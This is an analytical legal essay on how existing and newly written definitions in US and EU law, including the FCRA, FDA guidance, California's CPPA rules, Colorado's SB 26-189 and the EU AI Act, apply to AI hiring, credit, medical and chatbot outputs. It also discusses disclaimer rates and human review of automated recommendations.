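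*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of warning in 35,055 answers that 41 models gave to mental health questions. About 11% of the answers included a disclaimer that the model was an AI, was not a doctor or was not qualified, and 85% recommended seeing a professional. A model classified the answers, and it counted more recommendations to see a professional than human checkers did. In a test sample, it found one in 85% of answers, while the checkers found one in 74%.

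Models varied widely around the 11% average. Twenty-one gave the disclaimer in fewer than 2% of their answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus gave it in 91%. The rise from 0.97% to 11% does not show that disclaimers are coming back, because the two studies used different models and questions. The questions may matter a lot. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave disclaimers in 80.7% of its mental-health answers in the earlier study. In the later one, its rate varied with who seemed to be asking but was never above 24%.

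These figures matter most for a defence like OpenAI's in *Walters*, which relied on repeated warnings to the reader. Advice to see a doctor is a weaker warning, since a person can follow it and still believe the rest of the answer. Both studies accessed the models through developer interfaces, so they would have missed any notice a company displays beside its own chat window.

### Arranging the words to avoid a trigger

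A company that knows which part of a legal definition decides whether its product is regulated can try to change the product's output to avoid it. For example, a hiring program that used to reject 170 of 200 applicants might now only rank them, with recruiters opening the first 30 applications. The same 170 people would hear nothing, even though the program no longer rejects anyone.

The change wouldn't help under the FCRA, where a rating only has to be a factor in the decision. It probably wouldn't help Workday in Judge Lin's court either. Her July 2025 order covers the use of Workday's AI "to score, sort, rank, or screen applicants". To exclude a customer from the case, Workday has to show that it gave that customer no scores or rankings, or that the customer didn't use the AI features on its applicants. Under Chang's own test, the result depends on whether recruiters ever look past the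 first 30.

Credit law leaves lenders more room. Suppose an applicant asks for $10,000 and the bank's model would reject the request. If the bank offers $6,000 and she accepts, Regulation B doesn't treat this as adverse action, so the bank needn't explain why she couldn't have the full amount. She does get a loan, but she loses the explanation that might have shown her a mistake in her file.

The form of the answer has also mattered a great deal for medical software, because the FDA's 2022 guidance gave makers an incentive to add weak alternatives to a single recommendation. Danzis and Dworkin (2026), in *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software*, call the treatment of single recommendations the most consequential change in the 2026 version. The FDA's enforcement discretion now removes some of the incentive to add weak alternatives.

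Softer wording does less to avoid regulation where the legal test is whether advice is personal. Flathers and colleagues described the same cases to each model in the style of a clinician, a relative or a patient. When models mentioned two antipsychotic drugs for obsessive-compulsive disorder, they gave a dose in 80 of 211 mentions if the prompt was in the clinician's style and in 4 of 82 if it was in a patient's or relative's. Patient and relative prompts more often got hedged remarks about what doctors sometimes add. A hedged answer sounds like general information, but the model still chose the drug in response to one person's description. The study also suggests that anyone can get the clinician's version by writing like a clinician, so a developer can't assume that only professionals see it.

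Rewording investment advice doesn't make it impersonal either. If a company changes "sell half your shares" to "investors in your position often sell half," the advice is still based on the investor's age and savings. The company would have to stop using those details, which changes the product and not just its wording. The SEC staff's conditions for crypto trading apps are easier to satisfy by changing the presentation, because an app that may not praise an option can still sort the options by price and show that one first.

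Tests based on how heavily people rely on an output are the hardest to avoid by rewording. If SCHUFA called its scores "suggestions" and banks still refused nearly everyone with a low one, the CJEU's reasoning would apply unchanged. Such tests are also hard to comply with, because a company can't tell from its own product whether it has met the definition. It would have to find out how each customer uses the scores, and a customer could change that without telling the company.

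## What can lawmakers and regulators do when the old definitions fit badly?

When an old definition fits AI badly, regulators can ask the courts to read it broadly, or issue guidance and promise not to enforce the law against some products. Legislators can amend the definition or write a new one. California, Colorado and the EU have written new definitions for software that makes or influences decisions about people. The definitions differ on whether they cover a recommendation that a human approves.

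### Reading the old term broadly

Courts can read existing law broadly without waiting for lawmakers to vote. About 17 months after Derek Mobley sued Workday, Judge Lin accepted that the word "agent" could cover a company that screens applicants with software.

This approach is slow and leaves the law uncertain. When Lin hears the next motions in March 2027, the case will be more than four years old, and the parties will still be arguing about which applicants can sue together. No other judge has to follow her reading. Suppliers also get little warning, since a court applies its reading to things they have already done. And a judge in a discrimination case can't write a general rule, such as a duty to tell every applicant that software rated them.

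### Promising not to enforce

A regulator can usually move faster than a court. In January 2026, for example, the FDA promised not to enforce its device rules against some software for doctors, such as a program that estimates the risk of death after a lung transplant.

The FDA can withdraw that promise, and in the meantime the program is still legally a device, which can matter under laws the FDA doesn't administer. For example, most of Colorado's new AI act does not apply to "a medical device subject to oversight" by the FDA. The transplant program arguably still fits that description, so it could avoid most of Colorado's act as well as the FDA's rules, which it avoids because of the promise.

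### Amending the old definition

A legislature can amend a definition quickly when it wants to, and the courts must follow the amendment. Texas excluded legal software with a clear disclaimer from its definition of practising law only months after a judge ruled against a program that wrote wills.

But legislators tend to address the problem in front of them. The Texas lawmakers of 1999 were thinking of programs that fill in forms, and their wording may now exempt a chatbot that advises a tenant for months. The Cures Act of 2016 has a similar problem. Its test, whether a doctor can review the basis for a recommendation, suits software that follows written rules better than it suits language models. An amendment also repairs only one law at a time, so the Texas change did nothing for software companies in Illinois.

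### Three new definitions

The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules on "automated decisionmaking technology" apply when a business uses it for a significant decision about someone's loan, housing, education, work or health care. Under the agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), a technology counts if it handles personal information and its calculations "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking". A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the output without human involvement. A human reviewer counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

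The CPPA started with a much wider definition. Its 2023 proposal covered systems that facilitate human decisions "in whole or in part", according to the National Law Review's *California's Privacy Regulator Had Busy November*. A later draft covered technology that would "substantially facilitate human decisionmaking", meaning the technology was a key factor in the human's decision. Unlike the final version, that draft could have covered a score that a recruiter weighed carefully. Some commenters still found the final wording too broad. The CPPA disagreed in *FSOR Appendix B*, a set of replies to public comments, and said its definitions were tailored to protecting privacy.

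Colorado adopted a broader definition in *Senate Bill 26-189*, which replaced the state's 2024 AI act. The law covers technology whose output people use "to make, guide, or assist a decision" about an individual. Most duties apply only if the output "materially influences" a consequential decision, such as one about a job, a loan or insurance. This means the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying". A tool that only summarises or organises information for a human reviewer is excluded. The attorney general may write rules to clarify what counts as material influence.

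The EU's AI Act works from a list of uses. A system is high-risk if its provider (roughly, the developer) intends it for a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as "the recruitment or selection of natural persons" or credit scoring of individuals. Article 6(3) then exempts a system that does one of four modest jobs:

- a narrow procedural task;
- improving work that a human has already finished;
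- detecting patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment;
- "a preparatory task to an assessment" of a listed kind.

None of these exemptions is available if the system profiles people, which includes predicting how well someone will perform at work.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the exemption for preparatory tasks narrowly. Software that shows an official the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim may be preparatory, but software that recommends how to decide the claim is not. In the Commission's hiring examples, tools that organise CVs into a searchable database or schedule interviews are exempt. A tool that ranks candidates is high-risk even if recruiters can override the ranking.

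The guidelines also address companies that divide a system into harmless-looking parts. If one component sorts applications, another scores them and an AI agent coordinates the two, the Commission would treat them as one system when their joint output materially influences a decision.

### A recommendation that a human approves

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and a program recommends rejecting 900 of them. A recruiter approves 850 of those recommendations without opening the applications. She studies the other 50 properly and agrees with the program each time.

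| | Words that decide | 850 approved unread | 50 studied properly | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | "substantially replace human decisionmaking" | Yes | No | 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado | "materially influence" | Yes | Probably | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | "intended to be used for the recruitment or selection" | Yes | Yes | 2 December 2027 |

Under California's test, as under Article 22 of the GDPR, a real human review takes the decision outside the rules. That gives employers a reason to train reviewers and allow them enough time. It also makes the rules hard to enforce, since a rejected applicant can't tell whether she was among the 850 or the 50. Even the 850 don't get every right. An employer doesn't have to let applicants opt out if it uses the software solely to assess their ability to do the job, and the software works and doesn't unlawfully discriminate.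 It must still tell them about the software beforehand and explain the result on request.

In Colorado, the employer could argue that the recommendation did not affect the 50 outcomes because the recruiter would have rejected those people anyway. The argument may fail, since the definition also covers output that meaningfully alters "how" someone makes the decision. Human review matters more after the rejection, when an applicant can ask for a review by someone who considers the primary evidence and doesn't default to the program's answer, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". An employer with 900 rejected applicants will probably argue that it isn't commercially reasonable to do 900 such reviews.

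In the EU, the recruiter's conduct doesn't affect whether the program is high-risk. The Commission's draft states that human involvement "has no effect on the classification", because it can't change the purpose for which the provider built the system. Human oversight is one of the duties that apply once a system is classified as high-risk. This test is the easiest of the three for a provider to apply, because the provider can classify its product before anyone uses it. It is also the bluntest, because it covers even a ranking tool whose ratings every recruiter ignores.

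### When the software is a general chatbot

The recruiter might use a general-purpose chatbot instead of a hiring product. Colorado excludes software that converses with consumers if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its acceptable use policy prohibits using its content in them. A policy like Anthropic's, which allows such uses if a qualified person reviews the output, doesn't seem to qualify. The consequences for the developer may still be mild, because it must give employers documentation only if it marketed, configured, sold or licensed the software for these decisions.

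EU law is less settled. DLA Piper (2026) argues that someone who uses a tool such as ChatGPT or Copilot for a high-risk purpose may take on a provider's duties, because the user chooses the purpose. Article 25 of the AI Act does shift duties to a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. But under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a general-purpose system itself counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns that a blanket clause in the terms of service won't be enough to exclude those uses if the marketing or the examples for programmers make them foreseeable. The FTC took a similar view of Filiquarian's disclaimers in 2013.

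If the final guidelines keep this reading, a company that advertises its assistant for every kind of office work could have put a high-risk system on the market. But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the CJEU can settle what the Act means.

### The cost of starting again

New definitions take a long time to write and longer to apply. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for hiring and credit systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) point out in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the Commission's guidelines on which systems are high-risk were due by 2 February 2026. The draft appeared on 19 May, 75 days before the duties were to begin. Amendments published in July moved the start to December 2027 for Annex III uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.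 Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, expected the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

Colorado had to replace its first AI act within two years. Companies there may have little time to prepare for the new act, because the attorney general's rules on what to tell rejected applicants are due by 1 January 2027, the day the act's duties begin.

### Duties on the model, whatever its use

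The EU AI Act also regulates general-purpose models directly. Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 has required a company that puts a new model on the EU market to keep technical documentation, explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training material. Developers that publish a model's weights under a free and open licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk".

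The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). Article 55 requires developers of such models to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. Developers must also reduce the serious risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the July amendments expanded the enforcement role of its AI Office.

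The duties in Article 53 of the EU AI Act apply whether or not an output meets a definition. They depend on facts the developer already knows, such as how it trained the model. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, by contrast, a developer has no duties until someone supplies ratings for a purpose such as hiring, and it may never learn that this has happened. The information that Article 53 requires the developer to pass on could also help a start-up that has to explain how its hiring or medical product works.

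The duties do very little for the people a model rates. An employer could use a model to reject everyone with a two-year gap in their work history, even if the model's developer complied with Article 53 in full. Those applicants would not get a copy of the rating or a chance to correct it.

The model rules also rely on a definition, in this case a threshold for the computing used in training. A model trained with 11 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations is over the threshold and one trained with 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> is under it, although users might not notice any difference. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so the number may go out of date sooner than a phrase like "communication of any information" from 1970.

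### The argument over old law and new law

Old laws have the advantage of already being in force. Sruti Bhaumik, who applied for jobs through Eightfold's software in December 2025, could sue the next month, whereas Colorado's new act, SB 26-189, covers only decisions made from January 2027. Old definitions also tend to use general words that can cover new technology. SB 26-189 excludes some spreadsheets, but only if they don't use "machine learning, foundation models, or large language models", and those terms may be outdated in 30 years. Many old laws also let the injured person sue, while only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's new disclosure and review duties. Until 2030, he must usually first give a company 60 days to fix any violation he thinks can be fixed.

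The case against relying on old laws is that their definitions often cover the wrong things. Some cover too much. Read literally, the Illinois definition of practising law includes an accountant explaining a tax rule. Others cover too little, for reasons unrelated to the harm. Companies also may not learn that they met a definition until someone sues. Courts reduce this problem by sparing companies whose reading of an unclear law was reasonable, but the first people to sue may then recover little.

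Both arguments are easier to judge with an example in which we assume the people suing Eightfold are right about the Fair Credit Reporting Act. A program rates an applicant in Denver "2 out of 5: do not interview" because it recorded her ten years of experience as one year.

If an outside company supplied the rating and the employer followed it, the old law protects her well. The employer needed her permission to get the report and had to show it to her before rejecting her. The supplier has to investigate the mistake, and she can sue. Under Colorado's act, she gets a notice that the employer uses such software, an explanation within 30 days of the rejection, a way to correct the ten years and a chance of human review. The act doesn't require anyone to correct "opinions, predictions, scores", so it would help her less if the program had the right facts but made a bad prediction.

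If the employer ran the same model on its own computers, the Fair Credit Reporting Act would probably give the applicant no rights, and Colorado's act would give her the same rights as before. If the outside company supplied the rating but the recruiter never looked at it, the employer would still have needed her permission under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, but Colorado's act wouldn't apply because the rating didn't influence the decision.

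Colorado's definition therefore fits the harm better in all three versions, but the old law has the stronger remedy in the version where she most needs one. If the Eightfold plaintiffs are wrong, she loses that remedy and has to rely on discrimination law, which doesn't cover a simple mistake about her experience.

Legislators can add new rules and keep or repair old ones in the same law. SB 26-189 leaves existing rights in place, and complying with it is no defence under other laws. It also repairs an old law by making a developer potentially liable under Colorado's discrimination statutes when an employer uses its product as marketed and the product materially influences the decision. A Colorado applicant may therefore not have to prove that the supplier was the employer's agent, a question the parties in Mobley have been litigating since 2023. Contract terms that would make one company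 pay for the other's discrimination are generally void.

All three new definitions cover decisions that one party makes about another. They wouldn't cover a chatbot that tells an investor to sell half her shares or drafts a tenant's court papers, because neither involves deciding whether someone gets a job, a loan or a home. Whether those outputs are regulated still depends on the definitions in the Investment Advisers Act and the state licensing laws.
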